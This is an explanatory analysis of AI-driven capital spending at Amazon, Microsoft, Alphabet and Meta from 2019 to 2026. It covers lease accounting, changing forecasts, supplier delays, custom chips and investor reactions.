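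Trainium's attraction is its price. Jassy claims it offers considerably more performance for the money than the alternatives, and Amazon reported in October 2026 that customers' revenue commitments for it had grown more than twentyfold in a year. If the claim is right, a dollar Amazon spends on Trainium buys more computing than a dollar spent on Nvidia chips. This makes it harder to compare the four companies' capacity by spending alone.

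Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Only the chips it installs in its own data centers will add to its capex, because goods made for sale count as inventory.

Amazon's capital spending outside AWS goes to warehouses, robots, delivery equipment and a satellite network for internet access. Amazon's segment note does not list the satellites separately, so their share of the $46 billion added outside AWS in 2025 is unknown.

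### Jassy's case for spending more in 2027

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. Jassy's main argument is that customers use new capacity almost as fast as AWS can install it. He told analysts that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is about 6,200 a day. AWS also had $578 billion of unfilled orders, 鲍 reported.

Jassy's second argument was that Amazon has to invest now to keep its lead as AWS grows. He conceded that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but he considers AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity that cannot be postponed. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. He also assured investors that Amazon could fund the plan, although its free cash flow over the previous year was negative.

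The orders are better evidence than the revenue forecast, because customers have signed contracts. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Herrera found this figure in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The commitment averages about $11 billion a year, equal to 5% of Amazon's 2026 capex.

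The contract depends on Anthropic's ability to pay, and Amazon helps to finance Anthropic. It has invested about $18 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $15 billion more. The contract also runs for ten years, while Jassy expects chips to last five or six, so Amazon will have to replace the chips it installs for Anthropic today at least once during the contract, at prices not yet known.

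## Microsoft: leases, fiscal years and a changed forecast

Microsoft's capital spending grew from $18 billion in 2019 to $118 billion in 2025, and in October 2026 the company expected about $170 billion for the year. Its accounting makes these totals hard to interpret, although they don't include warehouses and delivery vans as Amazon's do. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, it counts the full value of a finance lease on the day the lease begins, and in July 2026 it changed an assumption that determines which leases count as finance leases.

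The table regroups Microsoft's quarters into calendar years, using its cash flow statements and earnings calls. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Calendar year | Cash paid for property and equipment | Capex including finance leases |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | 18 |
| 2020 | 18 | 21 |
| 2021 | 23 | 27 |
| 2022 | 25 | 28 |
| 2023 | 35 | 41 |
| 2024 | 56 | 76 |
| 2025 | 83 | 118 |
| 2026 (October forecast) | no forecast | about 170 |

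### OpenAI and the rise from 2023

Until 2022, Microsoft's capex grew by about 16% a year. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a new investment in the company, which press reports put at $10 billion. Azure was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so Microsoft's capex included the servers that trained and ran OpenAI's models, though not the investment.

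Microsoft's quarterly capex rose from $7.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $11.5 billion at the end. Its total for the year grew by 45%, while the combined total of the four companies fell. Fitzgerald estimates that about $9 billion of Microsoft's 2023 total went to AI, which would be about 70% of that year's increase. Capex then grew by 84% in 2024, to $76 billion. Microsoft was by then investing more than Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which added $53.3 billion of property and equipment that year on a similar definition.

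### The slowdown around the turn of 2025

Growth weakened in the first half of 2025. The table shows Microsoft's capex including finance leases, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter ending | Microsoft's name for it | Capex | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Q1 of fiscal 2025 | 20.0 | 79% |
| December 2024 | Q2 of fiscal 2025 | 22.6 | 97% |
| March 2025 | Q3 of fiscal 2025 | 21.4 | 53% |
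| June 2025 | Q4 of fiscal 2025 | 24.2 | 27% |
| September 2025 | Q1 of fiscal 2026 | 34.9 | 74% |
| December 2025 | Q2 of fiscal 2026 | 37.5 | 66% |
| March 2026 | Q3 of fiscal 2026 | 31.9 | 49% |
| June 2026 | Q4 of fiscal 2026 | 41.0 | 69% |
| September 2026 | Q1 of fiscal 2027 | 45.2 | 30% |

Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported in February 2025 that Microsoft had canceled data center leases totaling a couple of hundred megawatts. A month later they wrote that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. In April, Microsoft paused plans for $1 billion of data centers in Ohio, and its head of cloud operations acknowledged that the company was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects.

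TD Cowen attributed the changes to Microsoft having more capacity on order than it expected to need, largely because it had decided not to take on some additional work for OpenAI. Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to host OpenAI in January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data center project with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Microsoft described the changes as a matter of pacing and kept its plan to spend more than $80 billion in fiscal 2025. Nadella later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not wanted Microsoft to become a host for a single customer, or to build too much around one generation of chips.

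These accounts are compatible if the surplus was specific to OpenAI. A general surplus is hard to reconcile with Hood's warning in April 2025 that AI capacity would remain short beyond June. She had earlier expected supply to catch up with demand by then.

The canceled leases also don't explain the dip in capex in the March quarter. Microsoft counts a lease only when it begins, so a lease abandoned before Microsoft took over the building never entered the total. The cancellations would have reduced capex later, in the quarters when the buildings were due to open. Hood attributed the dip to the timing of lease deliveries.

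### The return to growth

In July 2025 Microsoft told investors that its capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. But in October it announced a 74% rise for the quarter and said that spending would go up further, Keegan noted on the news site Sherwood. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," Hood said, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Nadella planned to increase AI capacity by 80% during the fiscal year and to nearly double the company's data center footprint in two years.

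Hood now expected capex to grow faster in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, and it did, by 65% compared with 58%.

Part of the jump in the September quarter came from the timing of leases. Microsoft (2025) reported $11.1 billion of new finance leases for that quarter, almost a third of its capex, and only $19.4 billion of cash payments. In the March quarter of 2026, capex fell by 15% from the previous quarter, which Microsoft (2026) attributed on its April call to the normal variability of construction and the timing of finance leases. Cash payments rose slightly that quarter, to $30.9 billion, so the fall in capex came almost entirely from when leases began and equipment arrived.

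### Four annual figures from one company

Fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026. It shares its first two quarters with calendar 2025, which also includes the last two quarters of fiscal 2025:

Fiscal 2026: 34.9 + 37.5 + 31.9 + 41.0 = $145.3 billion

Calendar 2025: 21.4 + 24.2 + 34.9 + 37.5 = $118.0 billion

New finance leases came to about $28 billion in fiscal 2026 and $29 billion in calendar 2025. Taking them out gives two more totals, in billions of dollars:

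| Period | With finance leases | Without finance leases |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) | 145 | 117 |
| Calendar 2025 (January to December 2025) | 118 | 89 |

Each of these figures is a reasonable measure of what Microsoft spends in a year, and the highest is more than 60% above the lowest. Only the calendar-year figures belong in a total with the other three companies. Figures that include leases show how much capacity Microsoft took on, while those that exclude them are closer to what it had to pay for at once. Its cash payments were lower still, at $116 billion in fiscal 2026 and $83 billion in calendar 2025, mainly because it had not yet paid for all the equipment it had received.

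Microsoft's total for fiscal 2026 without leases comes to $117 billion, and its total for calendar 2025 with leases comes to $118 billion. They nearly match by coincidence, because a year's new leases were worth about as much as six months of growth. A figure of "about $118 billion" could therefore refer to either total. A similar coincidence makes the $383 billion total for the four companies in 2025 hard to trace.

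### Was the $105 billion estimate cash only?

In February 2026, with five months of the fiscal year left, analysts expected Microsoft to spend almost $105 billion on capital projects in fiscal 2026. If that estimate included finance leases, it was wrong by about $40 billion.

That is unlikely. Microsoft had already reported $72.4 billion of capex for the first half of the fiscal year, as Fortune (2026) noted in January. The table works out how much the estimate left for the second half under each definition, in billions of dollars:

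| Definition | July–December 2025 | Left for January–June 2026 | Actual January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex with finance leases | 72.4 | 32.6 | 72.9 |
| Capex without finance leases | 54.6 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Cash paid | 49.3 | 55.7 | 66.7 |

The first-half cash figure includes the $29.9 billion that Microsoft (2026) reported for the December quarter on its January call.

With leases included, analysts would have been expecting Microsoft to cut its quarterly spending by more than half while customers were waiting for capacity. Their quarterly forecasts rule this out. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, analysts expected $34.9 billion for the March quarter alone, which is more than the first row leaves for two quarters combined.

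On a cash basis, the estimate implied about $28 billion a quarter, slightly less than Microsoft had just paid, which would have been a cautious but believable forecast. The estimate therefore almost certainly excluded finance leases, though it is unclear from the numbers whether it measured cash payments or equipment received. On either basis, the actual figure was about $12 billion higher, an error of about 10%.

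Analysts did include leases in other forecasts. Oninvest's *Microsoft increased spending on AI hardware to a new record* compares the $37.5 billion for the December quarter with an expected $36.2 billion, which makes sense only if both figures include leases. Quarterly and annual estimates could therefore use different definitions even when both were called "capital expenditures". Averages of analysts' forecasts can also mix definitions if some analysts model cash spending and others model the company's own measure.

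### April 2026: $190 billion, including higher prices

In April, Microsoft gave its first capital spending forecast for calendar 2026. Hood expected roughly $190 billion, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reported that analysts had expected $154.6 billion and that the forecast was 61% above 2025 spending. That growth rate matches the calendar 2025 total of $118 billion, which includes finance leases, so the forecast included them too.

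Without higher prices, the plan would have been $165 billion, still about $10 billion more than analysts expected and 40% more than 2025 spending. Higher prices therefore accounted for around a third of the planned increase. They also accounted for about 70% of the amount by which the plan exceeded analysts' forecasts, if those forecasts had not already allowed for them.

The forecast implied a steep rise later in the year. On the call, UBS analyst Karl Keirstead pointed out that Microsoft would have to spend perhaps $120 billion between July and December, and asked whether it could get enough components. Hood was confident that it could. She said much of the spending would go on processors and storage, which are quicker to install than buildings are to construct.

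### July 2026: $175 billion, because buildings last longer on paper

Three months later, Hood lowered the forecast to about $175 billion and said the company's investment expectations had not changed. The $15 billion difference came from a new estimate of how long buildings last. From July 1, Microsoft assumed its data centers and offices would be useful for 25 years instead of 15, citing its operating history.

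Annual depreciation on a $1 billion data center that Microsoft owns falls from about $67 million to $40 million, and capex stays the same.

The assumed life of a leased building helps determine how the lease is classified. Under American accounting rules, a lease that resembles a purchase is a finance lease, and the rules set out several tests for this. One is whether the lease covers most of the building's remaining life. Another is whether the present value of the rent, meaning what the future payments are worth today, is close to the full value of the building. A lease that meets either test is a finance lease. The rules do not fix exact limits, but companies commonly use 75% of the building's remaining life and 90% of its value.

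Suppose Microsoft applies these common limits to a 15-year lease on a new data center worth $1 billion, with rent of $85 million a year. At a 5% interest rate, the rent is worth $882 million today. The other tests, such as whether the tenant will own the building when the lease ends, do not apply.

| | Assumed life of 15 years | Assumed life of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lease as a share of the building's life | 100% | 60% |
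| Present value of rent as a share of the building's value | 88% | 88% |
| Type of lease | Finance | Operating |
| Capex when the lease begins | $882 million | None |
| Rent paid over 15 years | $1,275 million | $1,275 million |

Microsoft gets the same building and pays the same rent in both cases, but reported capex differs by $882 million. With an assumed building life of 15 years, any lease longer than about 11 years on a new building was a finance lease. With a 25-year life, the threshold is almost 19 years. Leases between those lengths drop out of capex unless they meet another test for finance leases. If the rent in the example were $90 million a year, its present value would be 93% of the building's value, and the lease would remain a finance lease whatever the building's assumed life. This is why Hood expected "more" of the future leases, rather than all of them, to become operating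 leases.

The change applies to leases that begin after June 2026, so the whole $15 billion falls in the second half of the year. New finance leases came to $10.3 billion in the first half, so Microsoft was planning to take on considerably more leased space in the second half, even as its capex forecast fell.

An operating lease still appears on the balance sheet as an asset and a liability. The new treatment lowers free cash flow, because operating lease rent reduces it in full, while a finance lease reduces it only by the interest. In the first year of the example, the reduction is $85 million instead of $44 million, though Microsoft spends no more.

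Microsoft's later filings disclose the value of new operating leases, so readers can use them to check its assurance that its plans were unchanged. If Hood was right, that value should be about $15 billion higher for July to December than under the old assumption.

The new figure was easy to misread as a spending cut. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) explained that spending plans were the same, but its headline left out the accounting change. Microsoft's shares rose 15.5% the next day, which CFO Dive called the largest one-day increase in market value in stock market history. The accounting change is unlikely to be the main reason, since Microsoft had also reported strong cash flow and forecast faster growth at Azure. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, did not consider the change controversial. He thought Microsoft had struck a balance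 between investors who fear overspending and those who fear it will fall behind.

### October 2026: $170 billion, because suppliers were late

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, although in July it had forecast more than $50 billion. That forecast already allowed for the change in lease accounting, so the change cannot explain the shortfall. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Hood attributed the shortfall to delays in capacity from outside companies. Hood lowered the forecast for the year to about $170 billion and expected spending of more than $50 billion in the December quarter.

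The revisions since April, in billions of dollars:

| Earnings call | Forecast for 2026 | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about 190 | | |
| July | about 175 | −15 | Longer building lives move future leases out of capex |
| October | about 170 | −5 | Outside suppliers delivered capacity late |

Under the April definition, the October forecast would be about $185 billion, 57% more than Microsoft spent in 2025. The published forecast of $170 billion is 44% more. The 30% growth in the September quarter also understates the underlying increase, because the same quarter of 2025 included $11.1 billion of finance leases, mostly for data center sites of the kind that may now count as operating leases.

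At least some of the delayed capacity comes from GPU contracts. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), which cites Business Insider, some of these contracts slipped into the first half of 2027. They probably involve neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

A late supplier of rented computing power can reduce Microsoft's capex, probably because Microsoft treats some of these contracts as finance leases. If Microsoft has sole use of particular servers for five years, and servers last six, the contract covers 83% of their life and passes the 75% test. The July change concerned buildings, so contracts like this would remain in capex. Microsoft counts the full value of a lease when it begins, so a delay of a few weeks can push billions of dollars into another quarter.

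The neocloud Iren was one of the late suppliers, according to a report by The Information summarized in 信報's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to pay Iren $9.7 billion over five years for servers at a data center in Childress, Texas. Iren faced rising borrowing costs, and its project fell behind schedule. It is unknown how much of the $5 billion shortfall came from Iren.

Microsoft describes the shortfall as spending postponed to 2027, but some of the capacity may never arrive. 信報 also reports that Microsoft withdrew from a planned lease with another neocloud, Nscale, after delays in connecting a British site to the power grid. It cites a Bloomberg report that senior executives regret some of these deals and are debating whether to sign more. By then, late deliveries had come up on three of Hood's calls with analysts.

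The neocloud contracts make Microsoft's capex harder to compare with its rivals'. Ramaswamy argued in August, in *The Risks of Microsoft's Relatively Restrained Capex*, that Microsoft looked like a prudent spender partly because it rents much more data center capacity from other companies than Amazon or Google does. Capex includes rented capacity only if the contract is a finance lease, so the $170 billion is a poor measure of how much computing power Microsoft is acquiring.

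Hood expects capital spending growth to pick up again in the first half of 2027. According to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*, she attributes this to CPUs and GPUs, the higher cost of memory and storage, and the outside capacity that did not arrive in 2026.

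## Alphabet: slow growth to 2023, then a rapid rise

Alphabet's capital spending grew from $23.5 billion in 2019 to $32.3 billion in 2023, an average of 8% a year. It then rose by 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion. In October 2026 the company expected to spend $195–205 billion that year.

Alphabet's figures are the easiest of the four companies' to compare across years. Its fiscal year matches the calendar year, and its capex is the cash it pays for property and equipment. Platformonomics describes it as the only one of the four that doesn't use finance leases. Alphabet also has no warehouses or delivery vans to separate from its data centers. Published totals for 2025 therefore differ only by rounding. Fitzgerald has $91.5 billion, and Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) gives $91.4 billion.

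The table uses Alphabet's cash flow statements and reported revenue. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Year | Capex | Growth | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23.5 | −6% | 15% |
| 2020 | 22.3 | −5% | 12% |
| 2021 | 24.6 | 11% | 10% |
| 2022 | 31.5 | 28% | 11% |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 2% | 10% |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 63% | 15% |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 74% | 23% |
| 2026 (October guidance) | 195–205 | 113–124% | no forecast |

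Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, told analysts in February 2026 that the company builds most of its data centers itself and leases only occasionally. But by the end of September it had signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet's capex will not include the data centers it rents under these leases.

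### Slow growth until 2023

In 2019 Alphabet paid more cash for property and equipment than any of the other three companies. By 2023 Amazon and Microsoft had overtaken it. Alphabet's revenue nearly doubled over those four years, and its capex fell from 15% of revenue to 10%.

Platformonomics accuses Alphabet of skimping in this period and skipping its usual server replacement cycle. The company's accounting assumptions are consistent with that, as it raised the expected life of its servers from three years to four in 2021 and to six in 2023. Keeping servers twice as long would halve the number it needs to replace each year.

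Alphabet's capital spending rose 28% in 2022, partly because the company bought offices. Early that year it completed purchases in New York, London and Warsaw for close to $4 billion, equal to more than half of the annual increase.

### Why spending rose a year after ChatGPT

Google's management responded to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with an internal "code red". Yet Alphabet's capital spending fell 11% in the first nine months of 2023 from the same period of 2022, to $21.2 billion. Excluding the 2022 office purchases, it would have risen about 6%. Year-over-year growth reached 45% in the last quarter of 2023 and 91% in the first quarter of 2024.

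Most of the cost of a data center comes late in the project. The company first needs land and a grid connection, then a building, and then the servers, which are the largest expense. It also has to order chips well in advance. Alphabet counts capital spending when it pays, so a decision to expand can take a long time to affect the total.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, described the same delay in February 2026, telling analysts that the capacity available in any year depends on what the company did in previous years. He named power, land and supply chains as constraints. In July 2023, Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, had cited construction delays at some data centers as one reason spending had risen less than planned.

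Alphabet's spending probably rose later because the company decided to expand later, as well as because construction was slow. Microsoft faced similar construction constraints and still expanded quickly in 2023, although as OpenAI's host it could plan for the extra computing before ChatGPT's release.

### Guidance for 2025 and 2026

Alphabet repeatedly underestimated its spending once the rise began. In February 2025 it forecast $75 billion for the year, then raised this to $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October. The final total was 22% above the first forecast.

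For 2026, the company started with a forecast that would roughly double its spending, and raised it twice. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and growth is calculated from the midpoint of each range:

| Earnings call | Guidance for 2026 | Growth over 2025 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 175–185 | 97% | Demand for AI computing |
| April | 180–190 | 102% | Acquisition of Intersect |
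| July | 195–205 | 119% | Faster delivery of capacity |
| October | 195–205 | 119% | Unchanged |

In February Ashkenazi said the money would provide computing power for Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, to develop new models. It would also improve Google's consumer services and the returns advertisers get from them, add capacity for cloud customers, who were asking for more, and support Alphabet's smaller ventures, including the driverless taxi company Waymo. She said management estimates the return on each proposed investment, sets a total for the company after considering its cash flow and finances, and then divides that total among the businesses. Pichai expected capacity to remain short all year despite the higher spending.

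The April increase is weak evidence about demand. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi attributed the whole $5 billion to Intersect, a developer of data centers and energy projects that Alphabet had bought in March. Cash flow statements normally list the price of a company under acquisitions, not capital spending, so the $5 billion is presumably for building Intersect's projects. *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares rose almost 7% in after-hours trading after the results, while Meta's fell by more than 6% after it raised its own forecast. It attributed the difference to the growth of Google's cloud business.

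Some of the $15 billion that Alphabet added in July may be spending brought forward from 2027, because capacity was arriving sooner than expected. Demand was also growing. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed an 82% rise in cloud revenue to AI infrastructure and AI services.

Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, gives the company's capex for the latest five quarters. The last row of the table shows what Alphabet must spend to meet its guidance. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

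| Quarter | Capex | Growth from a year earlier | Increase from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 24.0 | 83% | 1.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 27.9 | 95% | 3.9 |
| January–March 2026 | 35.7 | 107% | 7.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 44.9 | 100% | 9.3 |
| July–September 2026 | 51.4 | 114% | 6.4 |
| October–December 2026 (needed) | 63–73 | 126–162% | 12–22 |

Third-quarter capex was 40% of revenue, up from 23% a year earlier, and exceeded the cash Alphabet's businesses produced. The company needs its largest quarterly increase so far to reach even the bottom of its guidance. An increase matching the second quarter's $9.3 billion would bring the year's total to about $193 billion. A result slightly below the range would therefore not necessarily mean that Alphabet had cut its plans. Ashkenazi warned in February that supply, component prices and the timing of payments could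 all move the reported figure.

Alphabet also expects capex to "significantly increase" in 2027. Ashkenazi first said so in April, citing customer and internal demand, and promised more detail on a later call. She repeated the forecast in October but still gave no figure.

The forecast increase for 2027 would not require quarterly spending to grow after the end of 2026. If Alphabet meets its 2026 guidance and then holds spending at that year's fourth-quarter level throughout 2027, it will spend $252–292 billion in 2027, 29–43% more than in 2026.

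### Servers, networks and buildings

Alphabet spends most of its capex on what it calls technical infrastructure, meaning servers, networking equipment and data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of this spending went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers, according to Ashkenazi's remarks on the October call, quoted by Platformonomics.

On the February and April calls she had given a split of about 60% to 40%, but that split counted networking equipment with the data centers, so the two are not comparable. If networking makes up about 5% of the total, moving it from one group to the other would explain the whole difference. The new percentages therefore do not show a shift from buildings to servers.

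Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years and data center components to last seven to 40 years. Applying the October split to the whole $51.4 billion gives about $33 billion for servers and networking and $18 billion for data centers. Both amounts are slightly too high because a small part of capex goes to other things, such as offices.

Alphabet bought $33 billion of servers and networking equipment in one quarter. Spread over six years, that will add about $5.6 billion a year to depreciation. This is almost as much as the increase in all of 2025, when Alphabet's depreciation rose by nearly $6 billion to $21.1 billion.

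### Alphabet's own AI chips

Some of the server money pays for tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs and other companies manufacture. Most of an AI model's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, and much of a TPU's circuitry is dedicated to that operation. GPUs can handle a wider range of work. Google has developed TPUs for more than a decade and uses them for its own services and its cloud customers. It also buys Nvidia GPUs, which many of those customers prefer. Alphabet doesn't disclose how much it spends on each type of chip.

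In April 2026 Alphabet introduced separate TPUs for training AI models and for running them. Pichai said the training chip, the TPU 8t, has three times the processing power of Ironwood, the previous generation. Alphabet claims the chip for running models, the TPU 8i, delivers 80% more performance per dollar than its predecessor, which would cut the cost of the same work by about 44%. That comparison is only with Google's own chips, so it doesn't show how the TPU 8i compares with Nvidia's.

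Designing its own chips, called TPUs, probably lowers Alphabet's capex for a given amount of computing. When a company buys an Nvidia GPU, the price includes Nvidia's design costs and profit, and all of it counts as capex. Alphabet employs its own chip designers and records most of their cost as research and development. Outsiders can't calculate the saving without knowing what a TPU costs to make.

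Cheaper computing has not reduced Alphabet's total spending. During 2025 the company cut the unit cost of running Gemini, its family of AI models, by 78% through changes to the models and better use of its equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, usage by customers with direct access to Google's models rose from 10 billion tokens, or small pieces of text, per minute to more than 16 billion.

Alphabet has also begun selling complete TPU systems for customers' own data centers. Pichai named financial firms and AI laboratories among the buyers, and argued that the extra volume helps Google pay for the next generation of chips. Like the Trainium chips that Amazon plans to sell, these systems count as inventory, not capex. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, and Ashkenazi linked the third-quarter increase to TPU sales.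 Alphabet spent $11.0 billion in cash on inventory in the first nine months of 2026, about 8% of its capex for the period.

### Which business uses the capacity

Unlike Amazon, Alphabet doesn't publish how much property and equipment each of its businesses adds. Search, YouTube, the cloud business and AI research all use the same infrastructure, and Platformonomics calls it a common error to attribute the company's spending to any one of them.

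Alphabet came closest to giving a breakdown in February 2026, when it expected just over half of its machine learning computing power for the year to go to the cloud business. This does not show that cloud accounts for half of capex, or about $100 billion, because machine learning capacity excludes the ordinary servers that store YouTube videos and index web pages, and the share may refer to computing power installed in earlier years. It was also a plan, made before Alphabet raised its spending forecast by $20 billion.

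In April an analyst asked for an updated split between internal use and cloud customers. Pichai did not give one. Earlier in the call he had said that when capacity is short, the company starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train leading models, then uses long-range plans for Search, YouTube and cloud to divide the rest. He acknowledged that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

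Even with full access to Alphabet's accounts, any division of its capital spending among its businesses would be partly arbitrary. Google trains a Gemini model once and then uses it to answer search queries, run the Gemini app and serve paying cloud customers, so there is no single correct way to split the cost of the training servers. Alphabet charges its businesses for infrastructure according to how much they use, but these charges spread the cost of past investments over many years and don't show which business a new data center is for.

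## Meta: from cuts in 2023 to data centers owned with partners

Meta's capital spending grew from $15.7 billion in 2019 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and in October 2026 the company expected to spend $135–145 billion that year. It entered the AI boom without a large cloud business renting computing power to others. Since October 2025 it has moved two large data center projects into separate companies that it owns with investment firms, which keeps much of their cost out of its capital spending.

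The table uses Meta's own definition of capex. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Year | Capex | Growth | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15.7 | | 22% |
| 2020 | 15.7 | 0% | 18% |
| 2021 | 19.2 | 22% | 16% |
| 2022 | 32.0 | 67% | 27% |
| 2023 | 28.1 | −12% | 21% |
| 2024 | 39.2 | 40% | 24% |
| 2025 | 72.2 | 84% | 36% |
| 2026 (October guidance) | 135–145 | 87–101% | no forecast |

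Meta's 2025 capex was 36% of its $201 billion revenue, slightly below Microsoft's 39%. Platformonomics overstates Meta's share at 44%, which would be the highest among the four companies.

### The rise of 2022 and the cut of 2023

Meta planned the 2022 increase a year before ChatGPT's release. David Wehner, then its finance chief, told analysts in October 2021 that AI was a large factor. Meta wanted more computing power to choose which posts and videos people see and target advertisements. TikTok was drawing users away with automatically selected videos, and Apple had begun requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people, so Meta had less data about which advertisements worked. The 2022 budget also covered ordinary servers, networks and offices.

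The increase came just after the company renamed itself Meta and committed to virtual reality. Little of the capex went to virtual reality, because Meta's spending on it is mainly for salaries and research. The company told investors in early 2023 that substantially all of its capex was for its apps.

In October 2022 Meta forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023 and attributed almost all of the growth to AI capacity. Its revenue was falling, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value the next day. Meta then lowered the forecast repeatedly. It switched to a data center design that could hold both AI and ordinary servers, and wrote off about $1.3 billion on projects it no longer wanted. In July 2023 it also attributed the lower forecast to savings on ordinary servers and to late deliveries, which pushed spending into 2024.

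The cut is therefore poor evidence that Meta was losing interest in AI. It also lowered the base for growth in 2024, when spending rose 40% from 2023 but was only 22% higher than in 2022.

### Growth since 2024

Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs to build AI more capable than people. Meta forecast $60–65 billion of capex for 2025 and spent 16% more than the midpoint of that range.

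According to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Meta owned $176 billion of property and equipment at the end of 2025, about five times as much as at the end of 2019. In 2025 its capex also exceeded its research and development spending, which is mostly engineers' pay, for the first time in six years. The difference was about $15 billion, up from about $2 billion in 2019, when Meta spent $15.7 billion on capex and $13.6 billion on research and development.

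Much of this property was not yet in use. Unfinished data centers, networks and servers accounted for $50.5 billion at the end of 2025 and $61.0 billion three months later. Meta starts depreciating them only when they go into service, so they had not yet reduced its profit.

### Guidance and share prices in 2026

Meta has raised the bottom of its 2026 range three times and the top once. Growth is calculated from the midpoint of each range, and amounts are in billions of dollars:

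| Earnings call | Guidance for 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 115–135 | 73% |
| April | 125–145 | 87% |
| July | 130–145 | 90% |
| October | 135–145 | 94% |

In January, Meta (2026) attributed the planned growth to Meta Superintelligence Labs and its core business. The April increase came mainly from higher component prices. The later changes left the top of the range the same, so they may mean only that Meta had become more certain of its spending.

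*Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter capex of $34.9 billion, or 54% of revenue, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Capex for the first nine months was $85.8 billion, so Meta has to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast range for the year. Its largest increase from one quarter to the next so far was about $11 billion, and repeating it would bring the year's total to about $132 billion, which is below the range. But Meta raised the bottom of that range with only one quarter left, which suggests that it already had delivery dates for the equipment.

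Meta's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading in April, when the company raised its spending forecast. They fell more than 8% in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s AI bill swallows nearly all of its free cash flow* (2026), but the company had also missed profit expectations by about 14%. In October they rose more than 5% because revenue beat expectations, even though Meta had raised the low end of its spending forecast.

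Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) linked the October rise to a more than threefold increase in profit. That increase is a poor measure of AI's effect because a large tax charge had reduced profit in the same quarter of 2025 and a legal settlement reduced it in 2026. Without the settlement, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, 12% more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 26%.

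### Spending without a cloud business

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can point to cloud revenue and signed orders when investors ask what their data centers earn. Meta uses its computing power mainly for its own products. Better recommendations may keep people on Instagram longer and raise the price of advertisements, but so can many other things, which makes the return on a new data center hard to measure. Meta also has no established way to sell spare capacity. Fitzgerald asks whether better advertising and engagement can justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

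Zuckerberg argues that building too little would be a worse mistake than building too much. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he told analysts in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). TipRanks' *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26* summarizes his strategy as building capacity early and aggressively. He argued that if superintelligence arrives soon, Meta will be ready for it. If it takes longer, the company can use the extra computing power for its apps and advertising, and in the worst case it can pause construction until its needs catch up with its capacity.

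The worst case would cost more than this suggests. A building would still be useful if demand came later, but Meta expects its servers to last five and a half years, so two idle years would use up more than a third of their life.

Investors' main objection is that Meta has not shown when the spending will pay off. The shares fell about 11% the day after Zuckerberg made this argument. In April 2026 an analyst asked him what signs would show that Meta was on course for a good return. Gerut reported that Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question" and said he was watching whether Meta was building leading models and products. He added that Meta usually reaches billions of people first and earns money from them later. Shareholders who disagree can do little except sell, because Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes.

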